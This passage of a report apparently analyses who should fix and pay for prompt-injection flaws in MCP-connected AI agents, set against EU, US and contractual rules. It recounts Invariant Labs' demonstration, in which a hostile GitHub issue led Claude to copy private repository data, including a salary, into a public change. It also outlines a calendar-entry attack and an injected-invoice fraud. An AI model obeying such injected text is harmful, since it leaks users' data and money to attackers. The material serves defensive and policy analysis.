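Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack in which one vendor's tool supplied both the hostile text and the private data. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and its official tool server lets an agent read and change them. Invariant connected this server to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through the account of a test user with both kinds of repository.

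Anyone on GitHub can post an issue, such as a bug report, to a public repository. Invariant posted one that asked for information about the repository author's other projects. When the user told Claude to look at open issues, Claude read the request, opened the user's private repositories and put what it found into a proposed change to the public one. The published text included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

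The attack combined what Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the attack needed no bug in the server, which acts with the access rights of the user's account.

Invariant's post mentions no private warning to GitHub or Anthropic before publication. Invariant says that the server's code is sound and that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem, so the fix has to come from the agent system. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant says many people choose "Always Allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* similarly concluded that everything had worked as designed.

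Invariant recommended access tokens with fewer permissions and a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. It sells software that can enforce such a rule. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also block legitimate work such as copying a fix from one project to another. DevClass describes a different proposal, made to GitHub's project, to show the agent only text from people with write access to the repository. This would hide most malicious issues from the agent, but also many useful bug reports from strangers.

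In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote tool server would scan calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access tokens, and block them by default. The announcement presents this as a protection against prompt injection but does not mention Invariant. GitHub acknowledges that the scan won't stop leaks of other data. Invariant's demonstration would still have worked, because the scan would not have detected a salary or a moving plan as a secret.

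Invariant may have assigned GitHub too little responsibility. Unlike C and D, which each handle only one half of the invoice fraud, GitHub's server both read the private repositories and wrote to the public one, and GitHub knows which repositories are private. It could hold any public change that follows a private read until the user confirms it. GitHub still couldn't tell whether the user had asked for the private data to appear in public, so this check would interrupt some legitimate work. GitHub could reduce the harm considerably, but only the agent developer could compare the change with the user's request.

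### Who can see, prevent and repair each fault

The three disputes involve several kinds of fault at once, which partly explains why the companies did not address each other's arguments. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) separates the kinds of fault in a similar way and puts mistakes in the design of trust boundaries and privileges in their own category. In the table below, "see" means a party can notice the fault from its own position, "prevent" means it can stop the resulting harm, and "repair" means it can remove the cause.

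| Fault | B, model provider | A, agent developer | C and D, tool vendors | MCP's maintainers | E, deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying injected text | See; repair in part, through training | See; prevent, by checking calls | Prevent in part, by limiting what a call can do | Little | Prevent in part, by connecting fewer tools |
| Unsafe default | Little | See, prevent and repair in the agent | See, prevent and repair in their tools | See, prevent and repair in the kits | Prevent, if there is a setting to change |
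| Excess permission | Little | See; prevent, by requesting less | Prevent, by offering narrower access | Prevent in part, through guidance | See, prevent and repair, by granting less |
| Weak tool authorization | Little | Prevent, by leaving out the tool | See, prevent and repair | Prevent in part, by requiring checks | Prevent in part, with a gateway |
| Unsafe combination | See, if A sends the whole conversation | See, prevent and repair | See only their own calls | Prevent in part, with shared labels | See which tools it connected; prevent, by removing one |

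Responsibility for fixing weak tool authorization is clear. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* describes how LiteLLM's test functions required a valid key but didn't check the user's role, so even someone with a low-privilege key could run commands. The flaw was in LiteLLM's own code, so its developers could find and fix it without anyone's help.

No party can fully repair a model's tendency to obey injected text, so it is more useful to ask who can limit the harm. An unsafe combination of tools is different, because the company that wrote the program connecting them can fix it. Anthropic wrote that program in the case of Claude Desktop, and also supplied the model. A company that sells only a framework has less control, because its customers decide which tools to connect and which rules to write. The AI Agent Index also found this division of control.

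The table doesn't show who ought to act. E can see that its assistant has both a mailbox and a bank account, but an accounts office in E's position may never have heard of prompt injection, so it may not know there is a fault it could prevent.

### Three rules for assigning the duty

The companies and researchers in these disputes relied on different rules, mostly without stating them. A repair could be the duty of whoever wrote the faulty code, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, or whoever chose the combination. Applied to four cases, the rules give these answers:

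| Case | Wrote the faulty code | Can prevent harm most cheaply | Chose the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's missing role check | LiteLLM | LiteLLM | LiteLLM |
| Calendar entry | Nobody | Anthropic | The user, though Claude decided to use the tools together |
| GitHub leak | Nobody | GitHub or the agent developer; the user, if well informed | The user |
| E's invoice | Nobody | A, with E's supplier register | E |

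#### Whoever wrote the faulty code

Ordinary software repair follows this rule. Its advantages are that the author knows the code, can correct it for every customer at once, and cannot blame anyone else. When the rules agree on who must fix a flaw, as with LiteLLM, companies have little to dispute.

The rule doesn't determine who must fix a flaw when all the code works as intended. Counting the missing check between calendar text and local commands as Anthropic's faulty code doesn't solve this, because it assumes that Anthropic was responsible for writing the check, which is what the rule was supposed to determine.

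#### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Scholars of law and economics call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". OX essentially argues that Anthropic is that party, because one change in the kits would reach every project built on them.

The comparison can be written as a formula. Suppose n products use a kit. Writing a separate protection costs a hours per product. Changing the kit costs k hours, plus c hours for each product to adapt. The change in the kit is cheaper if

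k + nc < na.

If there were 200 products, with a = 20, k = 200 and c = 5 (all invented figures), the shared fix would take the kit's maintainers 200 hours and its users 1,000 hours, or 1,200 in total. Separate protections would take 4,000 hours, so OX would be right in this example.

The result changes if the products need their own checks anyway. A shared platform must still decide which users may add a tool server, whatever the kit does. In the example, the total would then be 5,200 hours, and the 1,200 spent on the kit would be worthwhile only if the kit prevented mistakes that the separate checks missed. OX and Obsidian disagree largely about which of these calculations is more accurate.

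The rule works better when applied to each measure separately than to a whole flaw. The kit's maintainers can most easily add a warning setting, while LangFlow is best placed to require a login. For E's payments, A would handle the account check, E the supplier register and D a daily limit. None of them could do all three jobs well.

A fair comparison must also include the effort of learning about the danger. A GitHub user can create a token for a single repository in a few minutes, which looks like the easiest protection, but only for users who know why they need one. Companies can also misuse the rule, since each has an interest in describing another company's repair as the easy one and usually knows only how much work its own would take.

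#### Whoever chose the combination

Anthropic relied on this rule in its reply to LayerX, because the user had installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. The rule is fair to vendors who can't know what their tools will be used with. Google, for example, cannot redesign its calendar for every program that might read it.

The rule works best when a developer chose the combination. A company that puts a form for starting local programs on a public website has made a technical decision and should understand it. The rule is harder on ordinary users. With Claude Desktop, the user chose which tools to install, but the model combined them in response to a vague request. Anthropic also offered the extensions in its own marketplace with one-click installation, which encourages people to combine them.

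The rule would leave the loss with E, the party that knows the least about how the assistant works. E could protect itself by not connecting mail to payments, but A sold the assistant to connect the two.

The second rule is therefore the most useful for flaws that arise from a combination, provided that it accounts for what each party can be expected to know. The first is simpler and should apply to plain coding errors. The third makes most sense for developers, and for deployers who turned off a protection after a clear warning.

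### Flaws that have no product to name

Even when researchers know who should fix a flaw, they need a way to reach everyone it affects. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the supplier time to fix it, and then publishes the details. The public record receives a CVE number, which customers and their scanning software can use to check whether they have installed an affected product.

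This works for a flaw in one product, but for a flaw that comes from combining products, there may be no supplier that accepts the report and no product to name in the record. Neither LayerX's nor Invariant's report gives a CVE number. A company that had installed Google's calendar connector and Desktop Commander could search for each by name and find nothing about the risk of using them together.

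OX dealt with this by splitting its finding into more than 30 separate reports. Each supplier could then fix its own product, and several did. But the records do not show the common cause. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), published in July, three months after OX's advisory, describes the problem as a flaw in LiteLLM.

The numbers also fit the flaws poorly:

- **Two numbers for one repair.** LiteLLM's notice about CVE-2026-30623 covers the same test functions as CVE-2026-42271, and version 1.83.7 fixed both.
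- **One number for two routes.** OX and Obsidian found different ways around Flowise's checks, and both received CVE-2026-40933. Obsidian considers the latest version it tested still vulnerable.
- **The same number for two products.** OX's summary gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same number, apparently by mistake, because its full advisory lists them separately.

Other researchers had already reported the same weakness in individual products, including Cursor and the chat program LibreChat. OX found at least five such reports from 2025 and 2026, and each seemed to describe an isolated mistake until they were compared.

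Publishing a cause shared by several flaws can expose users to attack. OX withheld the names of three affected products, but a reader who understood the pattern could look for it elsewhere. Obsidian published its last way around Flowise's checks without first reporting that one to Flowise, because it expected that reporting each one separately would lead to "an endless cleanup cycle". It had already told Flowise about the underlying problem and recommended isolating the programs, but customers who relied on the official fix were exposed to the published attack.

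MCP's own procedure is better suited to shared faults, within limits. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the maintainers of one official kit, who check whether the other kits have it too and coordinate so that all the fixes and warnings appear together. If the fault lies in the specification, they bring in its maintainers. GitHub, which is authorised to issue CVE numbers, assigns them.

The procedure covers the specification and the official kits, but not the products built on them. It also excludes behaviour that the project regards as intentional, so it would probably exclude a report that the kits start whatever program a configuration names, however many products that behaviour had made vulnerable.

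The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a Security Interest Group for disclosure questions that don't fit one code repository. The group's page leaves advice on securing particular products to those products' documentation. It refers decisions made while an agent is running to a separate working group on "interceptors", which it calls the primary place to enforce those decisions.

The group could help in a case like LayerX's by publishing a joint warning that named the combination rather than a faulty product. For E's assistant, the group would warn that any agent that can read outside mail and make payments needs a check on new accounts. A could add the check, D could offer a limit, and E would know what to ask for before buying.

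## What contracts, official guidance and law require of each party

If company A refuses to repay the 4,800 euros, employer E will probably look first at its contract with A. E also has contracts with C and D, whose mail and payment services it uses. E has no contract with B, because A is the one renting the model from B. E would therefore have to claim from A even if B's model was at fault, and A could then try to recover the money from B. MCP's maintainers publish a free standard and have promised E nothing.

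### How a contract can divide the loss

Business software contracts often contain clauses on third-party tools, the customer's duties, excluded losses, a liability cap and indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other side. Suppose E pays A 150 euros a month under these invented terms:

| Clause | Invented term | Effect on E's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party tools | A is not responsible for tools that the customer connects | A replies that the email came through C and the money left through D |
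| Customer's duties | The customer must review important actions | A replies that an employee should have checked the new account |
| Excluded losses | Neither side pays for indirect losses | E and A may argue over whether stolen money is a direct loss |
| Liability cap | A pays at most the last 12 months' fees | E recovers at most 1,800 euros |
| Indemnity | A covers claims that the assistant infringes copyright | None, because nobody has sued E |

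Even if E won every argument, it would still lose 3,000 euros. The cap also reduces A's incentive to build the missing check. In the earlier example, the check cost A 50 euros a year per customer and prevented one fraud of 4,800 euros among every 50 customers. With the cap, each prevented fraud saves A only 1,800 euros, or 36 euros per customer, so A loses 14 euros per customer by building the check. The cap would have to be at least 2,500 euros for the check to pay for itself.

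A has a fair argument for some cap on its liability. It earns 1,800 euros a year from E and cannot control the size of E's invoices, so unlimited liability could bankrupt it. One compromise would be a higher cap for payments that break a written rule, such as payments to accounts outside E's supplier register. A can prevent those losses with ordinary code, and E can prove them from a log.

A's contract with B can also cap B's liability. Suppose one fraudulent email works on 1,000 of A's customers on the same day. A could owe them 1.8 million euros, while B might owe A at most a year's model fees, say 300,000 euros. A would bear the other 1.5 million even if everyone agreed that the model had failed.

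### What a shared-responsibility table leaves out

Cloud companies often explain security duties in a "shared responsibility" table. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software it operates, while the customer manages its own accounts, access rights and data. After the calendar dispute, a LayerX researcher called for a similar division for AI tools. For E's assistant, the table could look like this:

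| Duty | Party in a cloud-style table |
|---|---|
| Secure the model service | B |
| Fix coding errors in the assistant | A |
| Fix coding errors in the tools | C and D |
| Decide who may use the assistant and which accounts it can reach | E |
| Decide whether text from an email may supply an account number | Nobody |
| Pass on whether the mail system verified the sender | Nobody |
| Tell E when a tool's description or behaviour changes | Nobody |
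| Warn customers about a dangerous combination of tools | Nobody |

The first four duties each concern something one party operates, but the other four concern what passes between parties, so they don't fit naturally in a table organised by product. A could add "safe use of connected tools" to E's column, but E could not perform that duty because it cannot see where the assistant got an account number.

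A table on a website doesn't bind anyone unless the contract incorporates it. To be useful to E, the contract would have to assign each of the last four duties to one party and state what happens if that party fails to perform it.

### The NSA's advice on MCP

The US National Security Agency (NSA) concluded in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that the protocol's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees." According to TechInformed, the protocol's maintainers acknowledge in the MCP specification that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety.

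Much of the advice is for organisations that adopt MCP, such as E. They should:

- choose tool servers that somebody still maintains, since many popular ones are now archived
- keep an inventory of every agent and tool, with versions and known flaws
- run servers locally when they handle private data
- send outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only named addresses
- scan their own networks for servers that nobody approved

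A large company with a security team could do all this. E bought a finished assistant with two remote tools, so E can't run the tools locally or review their code. E could still ask A for the inventory.

The NSA recommends that developers such as A, C and D isolate each tool, log every call with its exact arguments, and treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step. It also advises them to block or restrict forwarding any parameter whose source is ambiguous or may be a user. If A applied this to payments, the account number could not go straight from the email to D's tool. This advice resembles the checks in CaMeL and ROPE, though the NSA doesn't explain how a program should track sources.

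Another recommendation is to sign messages cryptographically and give them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter or replay them. That would not have saved E's money, because A's program would have signed a genuine order to pay the wrong account.

The NSA writes that security proxies built for MCP are still maturing and may offer only partial protection. It blames the GitHub leak on the broad access that users grant to GitHub's tools, whereas Invariant wanted a fix in the agent system.

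Some of the guidance is already out of date. The NSA warned that session IDs could be stolen, but the July revision of MCP removed them. The NSA's complaint that MCP makes authorization optional still applies.

The guidance is advice, so A breaks no law by ignoring it. However, a court deciding whether A was careless may consider what a respected public body recommended at the time. E could also write particular recommendations into its contract.

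### NIST's work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. On 12 January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for views on securing agents, according to CADE Project's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*. In February, NIST launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists the initiative's subjects as security, identity and how agents from different suppliers work together.

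The compliance company Captain Compliance lists a separate NIST paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation, with comments due by 2 April. It says NIST also planned technical guidelines and model system designs. An agreed way to identify agents would help D distinguish payment orders sent by agents from those sent by people.

NIST's frameworks are generally voluntary, but large customers often copy them into their purchasing conditions. The law firm Pillsbury expects the initiative could influence procurement and checks on suppliers in this way. A small employer like E might benefit mainly indirectly, if a big customer made A meet a standard and A then shipped the same product to everyone.

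### The EU's duties to report and repair flaws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) creates legal duties for makers of "products with digital elements", which include software that connects to other devices or networks. Companies had mostly shared information about vulnerabilities voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026), but duties to report exploited flaws and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027 (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

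#### Which parts of the assistant the Act covers

Whether the Act covers the assistant depends on how A delivers it. A program that E installs on its computers is a product under the Act. The Act also covers remote processing that the product needs in order to work, if A designed it or had it designed. It doesn't cover cloud services that other companies develop outside A's responsibility, so it probably excludes C's and D's remote tools and may exclude B's hosted model.

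If E uses the assistant only through a website, the Act may not cover the service at all. Another EU law, Directive 2022/2555, sets security duties for medium-sized and large cloud companies. Two assistants with the same flaw could therefore come under different laws if one has a desktop program and the other runs only in a browser.

#### Components and their maintainers

From December 2027, a manufacturer must take care that components from other companies don't weaken its product's security. This includes free open-source components. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13 requires it to do three things:

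1. Report the vulnerability to whoever makes or maintains the component.
2. Deal with the vulnerability in its own product.
3. Share any code or documentation for a fix that it has developed.

Under these European Union duties, a company that sells a product built on one of MCP's software kits must protect its own customers, so telling the kit's maintainers about a weakness would not be enough. The product would still have to be secure even if the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intentional. The duties do not settle the dispute over whether the maintainers should change the kit.

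A must also assess risks from "reasonably foreseeable use", which the Act defines to include likely technical interactions. If A sells an assistant to read mail and pay invoices, it would struggle to argue that this combination was unforeseeable. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is harder to apply, because it refers to a weakness or flaw "of a product". LayerX's calendar attack arose from the interaction between two tools and the program connecting them, so a regulator would first have to treat the missing check as a flaw in that program.

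#### The reporting clock

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability must notify a national computer-security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform. It must do the same for a severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines are:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
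| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The reporting article sets no deadline for the fix. If A needed six months to repair an exploited flaw, the 14 days for its final report would begin only after that.

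The invoice fraud may or may not trigger the reporting deadline. A vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker used it without the system owner's permission. If the email contained a hidden command that the assistant obeyed, A would struggle to deny that this was a flaw. If the email only stated a false account number, A could argue that the assistant had done what the employee asked. A cautious company would report in both cases, especially since under the Act a notification doesn't in itself increase the sender's liability.

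A report could protect A's other customers from the same fraudster, but the reporting duty doesn't entitle E to any money.

#### Open-source stewards

The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The definition includes some foundations, so the foundation that now hosts MCP may qualify. A steward must have a documented security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with regulators. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development.

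A steward doesn't have the manufacturer's duty to ensure that the software meets the Act's security requirements. The European Union says stewards should have a light regime suited to their nature. This protects volunteers and non-profit bodies from rules written for companies with paying customers, but it leaves the costs with the manufacturers of the many products that use the software. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* lists manufacturers as subject to reporting since 11 September and stewards only "once applicable".

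### Who must pay under the Product Liability Directive

A separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. The law covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. In May 2026, the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

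The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now clearly counts software as a product. According to its explanatory introduction, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive therefore treats A's assistant the same way whether E installs it or opens it in a browser.

#### Defects that come from a combination

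A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, including products connected to it. A claimant could therefore argue that an assistant is defective because it lets calendar entries start programs, even if the calendar and the command tool each work correctly.

If a manufacturer integrates a defective component into its product, or agrees to let someone else do so, both the manufacturer and the component's maker are liable. The European Union states that making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, doesn't count as agreement. So if a user connects a defective tool over MCP, the assistant's manufacturer isn't responsible for the defect merely because the assistant supports MCP. The manufacturer is probably responsible if it presents the tool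 as part of the assistant.

Under the first rule, a claimant would ask whether A's assistant handled a foreseeable tool safely. Under the second, the claimant could also hold A liable for a coding error in the tool.

B's model would probably count as a component of the assistant, because the assistant can't work without it. B would have a defence if the defect came from A's design or instructions, for example if A had connected the model to a command tool without any check. Makers of free software supplied outside a business are not liable under the directive, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is. A could therefore be liable for a flaw in an MCP kit that volunteers wrote.

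#### How a claim would work

Suppose a private user asks an assistant to tidy a folder, and an injected instruction makes it delete family photographs. If A and B are both liable, the user can claim the full loss from either, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the user receives, but the user's own fault may. For instance, A could argue that the user had turned off a protection despite a clear warning.

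The directive also makes it easier for the user to prove a claim. A court can order A to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the user has shown to be likely. A can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would help in a case about an agent, since the user rarely has the model's input or the logs.

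A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. A manufacturer would struggle to use it for indirect prompt injection, because researchers have described the flaw publicly since 2023. The defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not on whether a complete remedy exists.

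The European Union forbids companies from limiting this liability towards the injured person by contract, so A's cap of 1,800 euros would not apply to the private user's claim.

#### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive would not help E. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for work doesn't count, nor does data used even partly for work. The introduction adds that "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss without any such damage, should not by itself create liability. Applied to several cases, the rules give these answers:

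| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E's company pays 4,800 euros to a fraudster | No | E isn't a natural person, and the loss is purely financial |
| A self-employed designer pays a false invoice | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A private user pays a false electricity bill | No | The loss is purely financial |
| An assistant deletes E's customer records | No | E isn't a natural person, and the data is for work |
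| An assistant deletes a private user's photographs | Yes, if defective | The user has lost private data |
| An assistant publishes a user's salary | No | A leak doesn't destroy data; data protection law may apply |

Even a claim over the deleted photographs may bring little compensation. The European Union notes that there may be no material loss if the user can restore them from a backup at no cost. The directive suits agents that break things or injure people better than agents that send money to the wrong place, as in the invoice fraud, whichever supplier was at fault.

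### Written agreements under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with companies that supply parts of an AI system. Article 25 applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes certain AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The maker of such a system must have a written agreement with each supplier of an AI model, tool, service or component in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act.

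The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised this wording in July to mention AI models explicitly. The amended text, shown in the European Commission's *Article 25*, still exempts tools and components that a supplier offers publicly under a free open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models.

The same law postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the Leaseurope trade association gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

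E's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because paying invoices isn't one of the uses listed above. That could change if E started using it to choose between job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one can become its legal provider. A would then have to give E technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But A can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

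Requiring agreements between named suppliers also poses a practical problem. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real AI supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. With MCP, a deployer can connect a new tool in minutes, and the agent's developer may never learn the tool vendor's name. It is unclear how the developer and vendor could already have a written agreement, or whether the tool would count as part of the developer's system.

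Where the article does apply, it could fill some gaps in the shared-responsibility table. For example, A could require C to pass on whether the mail system had verified each sender. But the required agreement covers information and assistance, and the European Union doesn't make the parties specify who repairs a flaw in the combination or who pays for the loss.

### United States law

American law on these questions comes mostly from court decisions and differs between states. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused damage. A published warning such as the NSA's could support an argument that a careful developer would have added a check.

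E would face a similar obstacle to the one in Europe. Many states apply an "economic loss rule", which generally prevents a business from using negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses that its contract could have covered. The rule has exceptions, but the contract would again be the natural place to start in a dispute over 4,800 euros.

Whether software is a product matters more for physical harm. US courts have often treated software as a service or as information, to which strict product liability doesn't apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce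 a final ruling on the question.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If E sued in California, A could not argue that the assistant had decided on its own to pay the fraudster. A could still argue that E had been careless, or that A's own conduct hadn't caused the loss. AB 316 doesn't determine how A, B and E should share the loss, since none of the three can use that defence.

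A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. A deployer can therefore be liable to outsiders for what its AI system tells them. The case involved a chatbot's answer and only one company, so it gives little guidance on dividing a loss among the suppliers of an agent.

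### E's claim for 4,800 euros

In Europe, too, contract and national law will largely decide whether E gets its money back. National laws differ even on basic points. German law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses from ordinary negligence outside a contract, while French law is more willing to do so. E's position against each party would be roughly this:

| Party | E's best argument | Main obstacle |
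|---|---|---|
| A | A sold an assistant for paying invoices without a check on new accounts | The liability cap and E's own duty to review payments |
| B | The model obeyed text from a stranger | No contract with E |
| C | The tool did not pass on information about the sender | C delivered the email as agreed |
| D | D accepted a payment to a new account without confirmation | The order came from an authorised customer |
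| MCP's maintainers | The standard has no compulsory labels for untrusted data | No contract, and no promise that the standard would prevent fraud |

The claim against A is the strongest, because A controlled the program that connected the email to the payment. E could argue that an invoice assistant that pays any account named in an email doesn't do what A promised. The result would depend on how A described the product and whether it told E to link a supplier register. If A offered that check and E left it off, E's claim would be much weaker.

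Payment law might also help E. Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before a credit transfer. If the assistant gave the real supplier's name with the fraudster's account, the bank should have reported a mismatch. E may have a claim if the bank failed to check. But if the bank sent a warning and A's program showed it only to the model, E's dispute would again be with A. E probably couldn't call the payment unauthorised, since it had given the assistant permission to pay.

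A lawsuit over 4,800 euros could easily cost more than that sum, so E would do better to settle these points before buying. It could ask A to promise that the assistant won't pay an account outside the supplier register without a named person's approval, and to accept a higher liability cap if it does. It could also require A to log the source of each payment, show bank warnings to an employee, and tell E about flaws in connected tools within a fixed time. A small customer may not be able to negotiate all of this, but E would at least learn from A's answers which checks the assistant has.
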